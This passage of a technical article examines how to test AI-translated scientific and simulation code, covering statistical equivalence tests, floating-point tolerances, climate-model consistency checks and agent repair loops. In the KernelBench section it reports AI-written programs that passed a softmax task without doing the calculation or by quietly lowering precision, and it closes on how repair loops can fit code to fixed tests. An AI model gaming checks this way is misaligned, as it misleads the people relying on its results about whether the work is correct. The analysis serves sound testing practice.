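The threshold formula also assumes that the samples are independent, but successive frames of a game are not. Suppose a tester records the ball's speed in 1,000 frames from each of ten episodes, and the speed stays constant within an episode. With 10,000 numbers from each program, the formula gives a threshold of 0.019. But each program has supplied only ten different speeds, and D between two sets of ten different numbers is at least 0.1. The test would therefore fail every time, even for two runs of the original. If Pong's test has this kind of flaw, comparing the original with itself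 would reveal it.

### Many tests and flaky tests

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of statistical tests in a suite. If a correct translation faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a rule that every test must pass would reject most correct translations.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests. At a level of 0.25% each, the chance of any false alarm in the suite falls to about 4.9%. However, each test becomes less sensitive. The 1.36 in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula rises to 1.83, which raises the threshold for 100 samples from 0.19 to 0.26. Returning the threshold to 0.19 takes about 80% more samples.

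A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Randomness-Aware Testing of Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Dutta, 2023) found that developers of machine-learning libraries often guess their test settings, such as how many samples to draw and where to set the limit for passing. The resulting tests tend to be flaky, slow or poor at finding faults.

A guessed limit can cause false alarms or let bugs through. Suppose a correct training program reaches an average accuracy of 92%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point from run to run, and the scores follow a bell curve. A test that requires 90% fails about one run in 44. A developer might lower the limit to 80% to stop the false alarms, but the test would then miss a bug that cuts accuracy to 85%. A limit of 88% would work much better, because a correct program would fail only about once in 30,000 runs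 and the faulty one would nearly always fail.

Finding that limit requires enough runs to measure how much the scores vary, and real scores may fall further from the average than a bell curve predicts. One of Dutta's tools therefore chooses limits using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Dutta's methods have improved more than 200 tests in over 60 open-source libraries.

Teams often use quicker remedies, such as fixing the random seed or rerunning a failed test until it passes. A fixed seed makes the test repeatable, but every run then checks the program on the same sample, which may hide the fault. Rerunning is worse, because a wrong translation that fails 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

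### Setting a margin and testing for equivalence

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the two programs agree and fails a translation only when there is strong evidence that they don't. Such evidence is rare when samples are few or scores are noisy, so almost every translation passes.

TOST, which Karten and colleagues use for policy transfers, requires evidence that the two averages are close, instead of passing a translation because no difference was detected. The tester first chooses the *equivalence margin*, the largest difference between the averages that wouldn't matter. One test at the 5% level must then rule out that the translation's average is higher than the original's by the margin or more, and another must rule out that it is lower by that much. A good translation fails if there are too few samples, so the team has a reason to collect more.

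In practice, the calculation comes down to one inequality:

gap + t × standard error < margin

The gap is the difference between the two observed averages, ignoring its sign. The *standard error* measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. If each version has ten scores and we treat them as independent, the standard error is √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores, and t is about 1.73.

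The procedure Karten and colleagues print doesn't match this. It uses the ordinary kind of test, sending the agent back for repairs only if the reward gap is "statistically significant" and accepting the translation otherwise. For policies trained in the JAX version of HalfCheetah, the standard error is so large that only a gap above about 560 points would be significant. The policies average 1,026 points in that version, so a translation in which they scored half as much as in the original could be accepted as equivalent.

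### The policy transfers, recalculated

Karten and colleagues report that all five translations passed TOST in both directions. They give the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds for each case, which is enough to redo the calculation if the scores in the two versions are independent.

| Policies trained in | Gap | Standard error | Gap + 1.73 × standard error | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
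| Pong, C | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Pong, JAX | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.0 | Yes |
| HalfCheetah, MJX | 9 | 225 | 400 | 100 | Not shown |
| HalfCheetah, JAX | 107 | 268 | 572 | 100 | Not shown |
| Game Boy, PyBoy | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Game Boy, Rust | 0.00 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.5 | Yes |
| PokeJAX, Showdown | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| PokeJAX, JAX | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | Yes |
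| TCGJax, Python | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.05 | Not shown |
| TCGJax, JAX | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.05 | Not shown |

(MJX is Google's version of the MuJoCo physics engine for graphics processors, and PyBoy is the original Game Boy emulator.)

Four of the ten cases don't pass. However, the scores aren't independent, because the same ten policies ran in both versions. A better analysis is to *pair* the scores by subtracting each policy's score in one version from its score in the other. If one policy scores 600 in both versions and another scores 1,900 in both, the scores vary widely between policies, but both differences are zero.

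Pairing the scores could make three of the four cases pass. The two sets of scores would need a correlation of at least about 0.95 for HalfCheetah policies trained in MJX, 0.82 for TCGJax policies trained in Python, and 0.72 for those trained in JAX. These correlations are plausible if most of the variation comes from some policies being better than others. Karten and colleagues don't say whether they paired the scores or publish the individual scores needed to check.

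Pairing can't explain the reported pass for the HalfCheetah policies trained in JAX. Their mean score was 1,026 in the JAX version and 1,133 in MJX, a gap of 107 against a margin of 100. Pairing changes the standard error but not the gap, and no TOST can rule out a difference of 100 when the observed difference is larger. The reported pass is therefore incompatible with the reported means. The higher MJX score, which Karten and colleagues describe as policies that "retain 110%" of their reward, is still a difference between the simulators.

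This doesn't show that the translation is wrong. Without pairing, the gap of 107 is less than half a standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. With pairing, the standard error depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, it falls to about 64, and the gap could still be chance. At 0.99, it falls to about 36, and the gap, at about three times the standard error, would be good evidence of a real difference in the physics.

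Ten policies were unlikely to be enough without pairing. If the two versions of HalfCheetah were identical and the standard deviation were about 500, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 100 would require roughly 440 policies per version. A wider margin would require fewer, but the team would have to justify it before seeing the scores.

In PokeJAX, by contrast, each group of policies won exactly the same share of battles in both simulators, because the same seed and actions lead to the same battle. This exact match is stronger evidence than a TOST pass, and amounts to an extra set of exact rollouts with a trained player choosing the moves.

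But policies trained in PokeJAX had a win rate of 40.6%, compared with 31.3% for those trained in Showdown, a difference of more than four times the margin. With standard deviations below 1 percentage point, that difference is too large to be chance. It doesn't affect the L4 result because L4 compares the simulators a policy plays in, not the ones it trained in.

The likeliest explanation is that the Showdown policies had less training. Karten and colleagues mention a training run that took under 15 minutes in PokeJAX and would have taken more than four days in Showdown. They matched settings such as the learning rate, but they don't say how many steps each group trained for. If the numbers were equal, the difference would be worrying, because it could come from an error such as a wrong reward, which changes what a policy learns but not how often a finished policy wins. To find out, someone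 would have to train policies for the same number of steps in both simulators and compare their win rates.

### A sampler with the right averages

A fault can go unnoticed when averages match, even with plenty of data. The clearest example in OpenAI's field report is bayesm, a statistics package marketing researchers use to estimate customers' preferences from their choices. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust.

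bayesm is a *sampler*. Given some data, it produces thousands of random draws from the *posterior*, the distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is. Two correct samplers won't produce the same draws, so Bai and Ho compared averages. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the original's posterior, and any result above 0.25 counted as a failure.

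The basic rewrite passed. Its main test used a survey in which 332 people chose between digital cameras. On a single processor thread, the largest gap was 0.177 standard deviations after 100,000 draws and 0.237, just within the limit, after 200,000. Doubling the number of draws should shrink a gap due to chance by about 30%, but this one grew by a third. The increase could still be due to chance, because consecutive draws from this kind of sampler resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. On eight threads, the gaps were below 0.05. Comparing two runs of the original package with different seeds would show how large a gap chance produces, but the report doesn't describe such a comparison.

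Bai and Ho then had the agent add two features, and both contained errors. One feature was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that explore the posterior in steps. The steps should be large for very uncertain quantities and small for those the data determine closely. The agent's code inverted the table of step scales, called the mass matrix, so the most uncertain quantities got the smallest steps.

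The error didn't show in tests on a model of customer choice, where the largest gap was below 0.1. All the quantities in that model were about equally uncertain, so the error changed every scale by roughly the same factor, and the program cancelled it out when it automatically adjusted the overall step size. In another model, where one quantity was about nine times as uncertain as the others, the sampler barely moved in one direction and overshot in the rest, and standard checks showed that it had not converged. As with the wrapped index and negative numbers, the error showed only on certain inputs.

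A second error, in how one of these methods built its path through the posterior, passed the comparison of averages because it distorted a different quantity, one that describes how customers' preferences vary. Bai and Ho found it with *simulation-based calibration*, which needs no reference implementation:

1. Pick a "true" value at random from the *prior*, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any data.
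2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset.
4. Count how many of the sampler's draws are below the true value.

With nine independent draws, the number that fall below the true value can be anything from 0 to 9. For a correct sampler, all ten counts are equally likely, because the true value is one more draw from the posterior for that dataset. If the sampler's draws tend to be too low, high counts become too common. If the draws are too tightly bunched, the true value falls outside their range too often, and both 0 and 9 become too common.

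Bai and Ho repeated the procedure 500 to 1,000 times for each model. The chart of counts for the distorted quantity sloped to one side before the repair and was about flat after it. Sample size limits this method too. With 1,000 repetitions sorted into ten bars, each bar should hold about 100, give or take 10 by chance, so a bias that raised one bar from 10% to 11% of the total would not stand out.

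The other new feature, HART, estimates how people's preferences depend on their characteristics. An R package already offered it, so the agent had a reference to match. On data from 946 bank customers, the agent's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the R package's, but 11 of the 14 average coefficients were out of tolerance, and the most important one was off by 1.2 standard deviations.

These results are compatible because correlation ignores any constant shift. If the reference predicts 1, 2 and 3 and the translation predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is wrong by 10. In HART, the cause was a rule for pulling extreme estimates towards zero. The original adapts the strength of the pull to each coefficient, but the agent used one fixed number for all of them. Bai and Ho tried other fixed numbers, and none brought every coefficient within tolerance.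 The exact count of 11 is partly due to chance, because changing only the seed also altered how many coefficients were out of tolerance.

### How climate scientists compare chaotic programs

Climate scientists have faced the same problem for decades, even though their models usually don't use random numbers. A new compiler or supercomputer is enough to cause a rounding difference in the fifteenth decimal place, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, that difference soon produces different weather. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), scientists in that position test whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones, rather than whether they are correct.

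Checking a new version of the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate program, used to mean simulating about 400 years with each version and having experts study the results. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) introduced an automatic alternative. Scientists run the accepted version many times, changing the starting temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴. This *ensemble* of runs shows how much the output varies when nothing is wrong. They then check whether a few runs of the new version fit within that variation.

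The original test simulated a year in each run. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, cut this to nine steps of the program, or four and a half hours of simulated weather. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe how the current version works:

1. Average each output, such as temperature or rainfall, over the whole globe.
2. Combine the averages into *principal components*, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the outputs that capture how they vary together.
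3. Run the new version three times and mark each component that lies too many standard deviations from the ensemble's mean.
4. Fail the new version if at least three components are out of range in at least two of the three runs.

The second step catches unusual combinations of outputs that each look normal on their own. For example, heavy rain and clear skies are both common, but heavy rain from a clear sky suggests a bug.

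The fourth step deals with the false alarms that come from running many tests. Suppose there are 50 independent components, each with a 5% chance of being out of range in any one run of a correct program. Three runs give 150 chances for a false alarm, so at least one false alarm is almost certain. But a given component has only a 0.7% chance of being out of range in two or more of the three runs, and the chance that this happens to three or more components is about 0.6%.

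Besides using such theory, the scientists test runs of the accepted version as if they came from a new one, and adjust the acceptable range until the false-alarm rate is what they want. Pong's test doesn't compare the accepted version with itself in this way.

Ensemble size also matters. If the ensemble is too small, the estimated spread tends to be too large for the most variable components and too small for the least variable ones. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that these errors don't cancel, so the test misses real changes in some components and raises false alarms in others.

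Averaging over the globe also discards information. A fault that moves rain from one region to another can leave the average rainfall unchanged. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say that this has rarely mattered for the atmosphere, where it is hard to change the pattern of an output without also shifting some average, but that averaging did hide the effects of changes in an ocean model. *HECT* (2020) proposes a version of the test that keeps more detail, arguing that the lost information makes the test more likely to miss changes that affect the climate.

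Scientists have used the test to check that the model still worked after moving it between two supercomputers. But a failure doesn't indicate where the fault is. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes one failure that took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition to explain.

AI-translated climate code now goes through similar checks. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes how Claude Code translated the Japanese atmosphere model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The agent analysed about 140,000 lines and produced 35,000. It tested each routine on inputs recorded from the original, and after each stage people compared short runs of both programs.

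Those short runs exposed a fault that the routine tests had missed. The translated model miscalculated the heat radiation reaching the ground because the agent had left out the code that calculates the surface temperature at the start of a run. The routine tests took that temperature from the recording, so they did not depend on the missing code. A test that shares finished random values has the same weakness, because the recording replaces the part that is broken.

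After the translation was complete, Ren and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each version, outside the agent's control, and found the results statistically consistent. They measured how far each quantity in each new run lay from the original's average, in units of the original ensemble's standard deviation. They didn't combine the quantities into principal components, so they might miss implausible combinations, such as rain from a clear sky.

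With 100 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so a test would usually fail to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations caused by the translation. Whether such a shift matters depends on the quantity and on what the model is for, so climate scientists would have to set a margin for each quantity before they could claim equivalence under TOST.

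## How closely must floating-point results agree?

Chaotic climate runs diverge because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A *floating-point* number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. A computer therefore has to round nearly every result, and two correct programs that round at different points produce slightly different answers. Exact agreement is unrealistic for most translated numerical code, so the team has to choose a tolerance.

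### Why correct programs disagree

The *machine precision* of a number format is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold.

| Format | Machine precision | Significant digits | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 16 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 2 to 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

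The gap widens as numbers get larger. Near 1,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Just above 16,777,216 they are 2 apart, so float32 can't hold 16,777,217, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The order of a sum then affects the answer:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

A simple loop adds a list from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the list into many parts, sums them at the same time and combines the totals. Even a correct translation from one to the other can change the last few digits of the sum. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, different hardware may add in different orders, and a calculation on part of an array may not match, bit for bit, the same part of a calculation on the whole array.

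Translations often change the number format as well. Python's floats are float64, and NumPy uses float64 by default. JAX and PyTorch default to float32, which takes half the memory and runs much faster on most graphics processors. Moving a NumPy program to JAX can therefore reduce the precision of its results from 16 digits to seven, even though every formula looks the same.

A floating-point calculation can also overflow at an intermediate step even when the final result would fit. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a float32 vector with two entries of 10²⁰. Its length is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which float32 can hold, but the usual calculation squares the entries first. The squares are 10⁴⁰, which is too large for float32, so the program returns infinity.

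### The usual comparison rule

Most numerical libraries compare two numbers a and b with this rule:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed difference, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows a difference proportional to the size of b. With both set to 0.001, the rule allows a difference of about 1 when b is 1,000, which is 0.1%. When b is 0.0001, it allows a difference of about 0.001, which is ten times b. The absolute tolerance is needed because the relative tolerance allows no difference when b is 0, but with it, the test checks almost nothing when b is much smaller than atol.

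Whether a test catches an invalid result also depends on how the programmer writes the comparison. An invalid calculation such as 0/0 produces the special value NaN ("not a number"), and any <, ≤, > or ≥ comparison with NaN is false. A test that fails if the difference is greater than the tolerance will therefore accept NaN, while one that passes if the difference is at most the tolerance will reject it.

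For arrays, the test has to combine many differences into one number, called a *norm*. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the max norm is the largest absolute difference. If each program outputs a million numbers, a harmless change in rounding might shift all of them by 0.000001, while a bug might shift just one by 0.5.

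| Norm | Rounding in every number | Bug in one number |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Max | 0.000001 | 0.5 |

The L1 norm makes the rounding look worse than the bug. The average absolute difference would do the same, because it is the L1 norm divided by a million. The max norm is usually the best choice for finding a fault in a few places, and Karten and colleagues use it for HalfCheetah, where no component of the output may differ by more than 0.001. It is worse at detecting a small bias in every number, which the average signed difference would show.

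### A wrong answer that passes

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error. Programmers call this *cancellation*. For example, at x = 0.0001, cos x is about 0.999999995, so 1 − cos x should be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But the largest float32 number below 1 is about 0.99999994. The cosine is much closer to 1 than to that number, so it rounds to 1 and the program returns 0.

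The difference from the right answer is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which passes an absolute tolerance of 0.001 and even the default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ in NumPy and PyTorch. It would fail a purely relative tolerance at any ordinary setting, because the error is 100% of the right answer.

Whether this error matters depends on what the program does next. If it adds the result to 1, the error disappears. If it divides the result by x², it gets 0 instead of about 0.5. A test of the intermediate result with an absolute tolerance would pass, but a test after the division would fail.

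The formula 2 sin²(x/2) equals 1 − cos x and gives the right answer in float32, because it doesn't subtract nearly equal numbers. A translator that keeps 1 − cos x can therefore turn a working float64 program into a broken float32 one. If the original also ran in float32, both versions would return 0 and a differential test would show agreement.

### How errors grow during a rollout

In a simulator, the rounding error from one step carries into the next. Suppose the system is sensitive enough that a small difference doubles every 10 steps, and the two programs start one machine precision apart.

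| Step | Difference in float32 | Difference in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000012 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50 | 0.0000038 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.00012 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 130 | 0.00098 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 200 | 0.125 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 420 | As large as the motion itself | 0.00098 |

The float32 programs differ by 0.001 after about 130 steps, and the float64 programs after about 420. More than doubling the number of digits therefore delays this by only about 290 steps. By step 1,000, two correct programs in either format would share only their general behaviour.

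A tolerance of 0.001 allows a float32 error to double about 13 times. HalfCheetah episodes normally last 1,000 steps. If the rollouts of Karten and colleagues ran that long and all stayed within 0.001, differences doubled at most about once every 77 steps on average. This is possible because the robot's joints have springs and dampers that shrink small differences, but it is still a demanding result for a robot whose feet keep hitting the ground.

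Contact makes things worse because it can turn a tiny difference into a large one in a single step. For example, a crude simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds might model a ball falling at 5 metres a second, reversing its velocity at any step where its height is 0 or less. If one program computes a height of −0.00000001 metres and the other +0.00000001, the ball bounces in the first and is 5 cm above the floor one step later, while in the second it keeps falling and ends up 5 cm below. The difference has grown from 20 billionths of a metre to 10 cm, which is equivalent to about 22 doublings.

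Using more digits makes it rarer for a rounding difference to change the time step in which a simulated ball bounces, but doesn't reduce the effect when it happens. If the ball moves 5 cm per step, a height difference of 20 billionths of a metre changes the step of the bounce about once in 2.5 million landings. A difference that has grown to 0.1 mm changes it about once in 500. The jumps are smaller in MuJoCo because its contact forces build up gradually. However, any other branch in the code can also magnify a small difference. For example, a game that rounds damage down to a whole number will turn 2.9999998 into 2 and 3.0000002 into 3.

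A long rollout with a fixed tolerance may therefore reject a correct translation near the end, while near the start it accepts errors thousands of times larger than rounding would explain. One remedy is to copy the reference's state into the translation before every step, advance both by one step and compare the results. Errors can't accumulate, so the tolerance can be much tighter. However, copied values can hide missing code, as Ren and colleagues found with recorded surface temperatures in their climate model, so a team should run both kinds of test.

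### HalfCheetah's four failures

Four of HalfCheetah's 140 tests failed. Karten and colleagues say these tests had tight tolerances, and they attribute the failures to the difference between float32 and float64. The translation and MJX both run in float32, so the float64 values presumably come from MuJoCo, which normally uses float64.

The explanation is plausible. If a test requires a result to match a float64 value to ten digits, a float32 program can pass only by luck. The explanation is also consistent with the successful rollouts, because their tolerance of 0.001 is about 8,400 times float32's machine precision.

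A small mistake in the physics could also produce this pattern of failing tight tests and passing loose ones. Suppose the reference uses 9.81 for gravity and the translation uses 9.80665, the standard value in many reference tables. After one step of 0.01 seconds in free fall, the speeds differ by 0.00003 metres a second, which fails a tight test but passes the rollout test. After a quarter of a second in the air, the difference is still below 0.001.

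Running both programs in float64 would show whether rounding causes the gap. If it does, the gap should shrink enormously, because float64 is about 500 million times as precise as float32. If the formulas or constants differ instead, the gap should barely change.

| Cause | Gap in float32 | Gap in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding alone | 0.000001 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gravity of 9.80665 instead of 9.81 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

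JAX has a single setting that enables float64, so for HalfCheetah the experiment should take minutes. The comparison should cover one step or a few, since a long rollout could amplify even float64 rounding. A few details can spoil it:

- The code may still convert some values to float32 explicitly. A constant of 0.1 that has passed through float32 is wrong by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the error remains after the program converts it back.
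- HalfCheetah's contact solver works by repeated approximation. If it stops when the remaining error is below 10⁻⁶, say, the programs may still differ by about that much in float64.

A gap that closes partway, to 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶, should therefore prompt someone to look for these causes before blaming the physics.

Even when the gap closes completely, the float32 version may not be good enough. The faulty result for 1 − cos x also disappears in float64, but users of the translation will run it in float32. The experiment identifies the cause of a failure, but someone still has to decide whether the lost precision matters.

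### Tolerances that are too loose

The best-documented cases of loose tolerances come from *KernelBench*, a benchmark of 250 tasks in which an AI model rewrites PyTorch code as faster code for graphics processors. This resembles translation, with the PyTorch version as the reference. The model gets credit for speed if the new code's output is close enough to the original's.

For a long time, floating-point results counted as matching if they agreed within atol = rtol = 0.01. Nagaitsev, Grbcic and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept this tolerance so that they could compare their results with earlier work. They point out that on some tasks a program can switch from float32 to float16 and still pass. Their best system made 30 neural-network components 2.88 times as fast on average. When they excluded every solution that reduced precision,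 the average speedup fell to 2.12, although the system might have done better if the prompts had discouraged such solutions.

Lower precision is legitimate if the user accepts it, and many neural networks run well in float16. But a test on a few random inputs can't show that it is safe. In float16, squaring 300 gives infinity, because 90,000 is above the format's limit of 65,504. Nagaitsev and colleagues say that reducing precision was safe for the inputs they tested and that a stronger guarantee would need more analysis.

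A loose tolerance can also accept a program that skips the calculation. One KernelBench task is *softmax*, which turns each row of a table into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so the average entry is about 0.0000025. A program that returned only zeros would be within 0.01 of the right answer everywhere. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two AI-written programs that passed this task without doing the calculation. A check that every row adds up to 1 would reject the all-zero output without needing the reference.

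Some tasks were weak in other ways. The AI evaluation organisation METR removed 43 tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark, according to *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab. METR's reasons included outputs smaller than 0.01 and calculations that always give the same answer. For example, the mean of a softmax over n numbers is always 1/n, so a program can be exactly right without using the numbers' values.

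As of March 2026, KernelBench's code, which *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) cites, sets the tolerance by number format. It now allows 0.0001 for float32 and still allows 0.01 for float16 and bfloat16. Returning zeros for softmax still passes at both tolerances, because even 0.0001 is about 40 times the average entry in the correct output.

Tightening the tolerance creates its own problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared limits of 0.001 and 0.0001 on programs written by GPT-5.5. On the simplest tasks, the tighter limit reduced the share judged correct from 99% to 83%. It also raised the average speed of the accepted programs from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, but only because it excluded slow programs from the average.

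*KernelBench-Verified* attributes most of the new failures to legitimate differences in the order of summation, and considers a tolerance of 0.0001 too strict. This is plausible because, by its estimate, the error in a sum of N numbers grows with the square root of N. For a million numbers, the error is about 0.00006, which is 1,000 times the error of a single rounding and close to the tolerance. But some of the rejected programs may also have used lower precision or contained small bugs. Comparing each program and PyTorch with a float64 calculation would help distinguish these cases, since a program that only adds in a different order should be about as accurate as PyTorch.

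For bfloat16, there may be no good fixed tolerance. *MKEvolve* (2026) planted bugs in two parts of a neural network and tried several limits:

| Part of the network | Tolerance | Correct outputs | Planted bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block | 0.001 | All rejected | Not useful |
| Attention block | 0.01 | Usable | 2 of 5 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.01 | All rejected | Not useful |
| Feed-forward block | 0.1 | Usable | 2 of 6 |

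Each block combines several operations, and their rounding errors build up in the final output. *MKEvolve* therefore compares the result of each operation separately, with its own tolerance. The same argument supports testing HalfCheetah's mass matrix by itself, but in *MKEvolve* the smaller tests also allow tighter tolerances.

The tolerance may not be the main problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that the standard check misses faults mostly because of what it tests, and only secondarily because of its threshold. Several of the paper's own checks support this because they need no tolerance. They test whether a program gives the same result twice, works on arrays of other sizes, and propagates infinities and NaNs instead of hiding them, and no choice of atol or rtol would make up for leaving those tests out. A weaker part of the paper's evidence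 is that its check disagreed with the standard one 1,487 times in one direction and 14 in the other. The paper claims that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions, but this seems backwards, because a stricter check rejects more programs and accepts no extra ones.

### MHCflurry's padding

MHCflurry's developers had to tell rounding differences from real mistakes when moving the program from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries to PyTorch. MHCflurry uses neural networks to predict which *peptides*, or protein fragments, a cell will display to the immune system. In early 2025, one developer spent a week attempting the move with the AI models of the time, but gave up after porting one component. A year later, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, took turns writing and reviewing the code. They changed nearly 10,000 lines between late January and mid-March 2026, according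 to OpenAI's field report.

The developers made testing much simpler by having the new version load the old version's trained weights, the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Retraining would have produced different networks, which the team would have had to compare statistically. With the same weights, both versions should make the same predictions apart from rounding. The developers compared the two versions' predictions on 315 combinations of a peptide and an *allele*, a variant of the gene for the molecule that displays the peptide.

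Networks that looked the same kept giving different results. Some of the differences were genuine numerical ones between the libraries, but others came from mistakes in the port or from different default settings. One such default was *padding*. A convolution slides a small window along a sequence, and at the ends the window hangs over the edge, so the library has to fill in the missing values. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and the window averages three neighbours:

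- Filling in zeros gives (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 at the first position.
- Repeating the edge value gives (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 at the first position.
- Both give 2 in the middle.

After several more layers, such a difference could shrink until it looks like rounding error. It would still be there in float64, however, and would be largest near the ends of the sequence. The ends make up much of a peptide, which is typically only about ten amino acids long.

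The final version matched the old predictions to within small absolute and relative tolerances. Using both makes sense because the outputs differ widely in scale. Predicted binding strengths range from a few to about 50,000 nanomolar, while other scores lie between 0 and 1. An absolute tolerance of 1 nanomolar would be strict for a prediction of 20,000 but loose for one of 5.

OpenAI's report doesn't give the tolerances or separate results for CPUs and GPUs. The hardware could matter because the PyTorch version of MHCflurry adds support for Apple GPUs, according to the project's page, *MHC Binding Predictor*. A test release of the next version also lets users train with TF32, an Nvidia mode that rounds the inputs of float32 matrix multiplications to about three digits. Predictions that agree closely on one machine may agree less closely on another. Even a small difference can affect a decision,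 because researchers often treat a peptide as a binder if its predicted value is below 500 nanomolar. Predictions of 499.99 and 500.01 would therefore lead to different conclusions.

### Setting the tolerance from the reference

People usually pick tolerances by hand. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, found that test authors copy thresholds from one test to another and rarely revisit them. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) puts typical tolerances at 10 to 1,000 times the programs' actual error. A better way to set them is to measure how much the reference's own results vary when nothing is wrong.

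The simplest way to measure the expected rounding error is to run the reference in both float32 and float64. If the two runs differ by 0.000002 on some input, a float32 translation that differs from the float64 run by 0.000003 is acceptable. One that differs by 0.0005 is worth investigating, even though it would pass a limit of 0.001. *The Correctness Illusion* checked 24 programs against a float64 reference on varied inputs. The check caught all nine faulty programs and accepted all 15 correct ones. The set was small and made for the purpose, so the result is encouraging but provides little evidence about rarer bugs.

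This method gives too generous a tolerance if the reference's float32 formula is itself bad. Testers can avoid this by changing the *input* slightly, running the reference in float64 and seeing how far the output moves. When x is near 0, changing it by one part in a million changes 1 − cos x by about two parts in a million. The answer isn't very sensitive to the input, so a good float32 program should get nearly seven digits right, and one that returns 0 is using a bad formula. By contrast, when a program subtracts 1 from an input of 1.000001, changing the input by float32's machine precision changes the answer by 12%, so no formula can do much better than that if the input arrives in float32.

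Another option is to calibrate the tolerance on many runs. *MKEvolve* measures the error of a correct version of each operation over 20 runs, then sets the tolerance at the largest error plus three standard deviations. Sarkar similarly uses the errors recorded in accumulated test runs. The runs must come from versions that the team trusts, because calibrating on the translation would build its faults into the tolerance. They should also cover the input sizes that users need, since a tolerance measured on sums of 1,000 numbers may be too tight for sums of a million.

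For a rollout, the tolerance should change with time. A team can run the reference twice from initial states that differ by about one float32 rounding error and record how quickly the two runs separate. In the example where differences double every 10 steps, a limit of ten times the expected difference would be 0.000005 at step 20 and 0.0012 at step 100. An error of 0.0001 at step 20 would exceed this limit but pass under a fixed limit of 0.001. Once the two runs have separated completely, comparing individual steps is pointless, so the team has to compare distributions instead.

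## What changes when the translator repairs its code until the tests pass?

Few AI translations pass their tests on the first attempt. The usual remedy is a *repair loop*, which runs the tests, shows the agent what failed, lets it change the code, and repeats until nothing fails. Karten and colleagues used one for all five of their simulators, and most of the other projects described so far worked similarly. The loop usually improves the code, but it also makes a passing result harder to interpret, because the agent kept changing the code until it got one.

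### Why a pass after repairs is weaker evidence

Suppose a suite compares a translated function with the original on 100 fixed inputs. A lookup table that stores the correct outputs for those inputs and returns 0 for everything else would pass every test. The formula for 100 clean tests would put its failure rate below 2.95%, but the true rate is close to 100%. The formula assumes that the test inputs had no influence on the code. Here they determined the code, so the 100 passes are no evidence about any other input.

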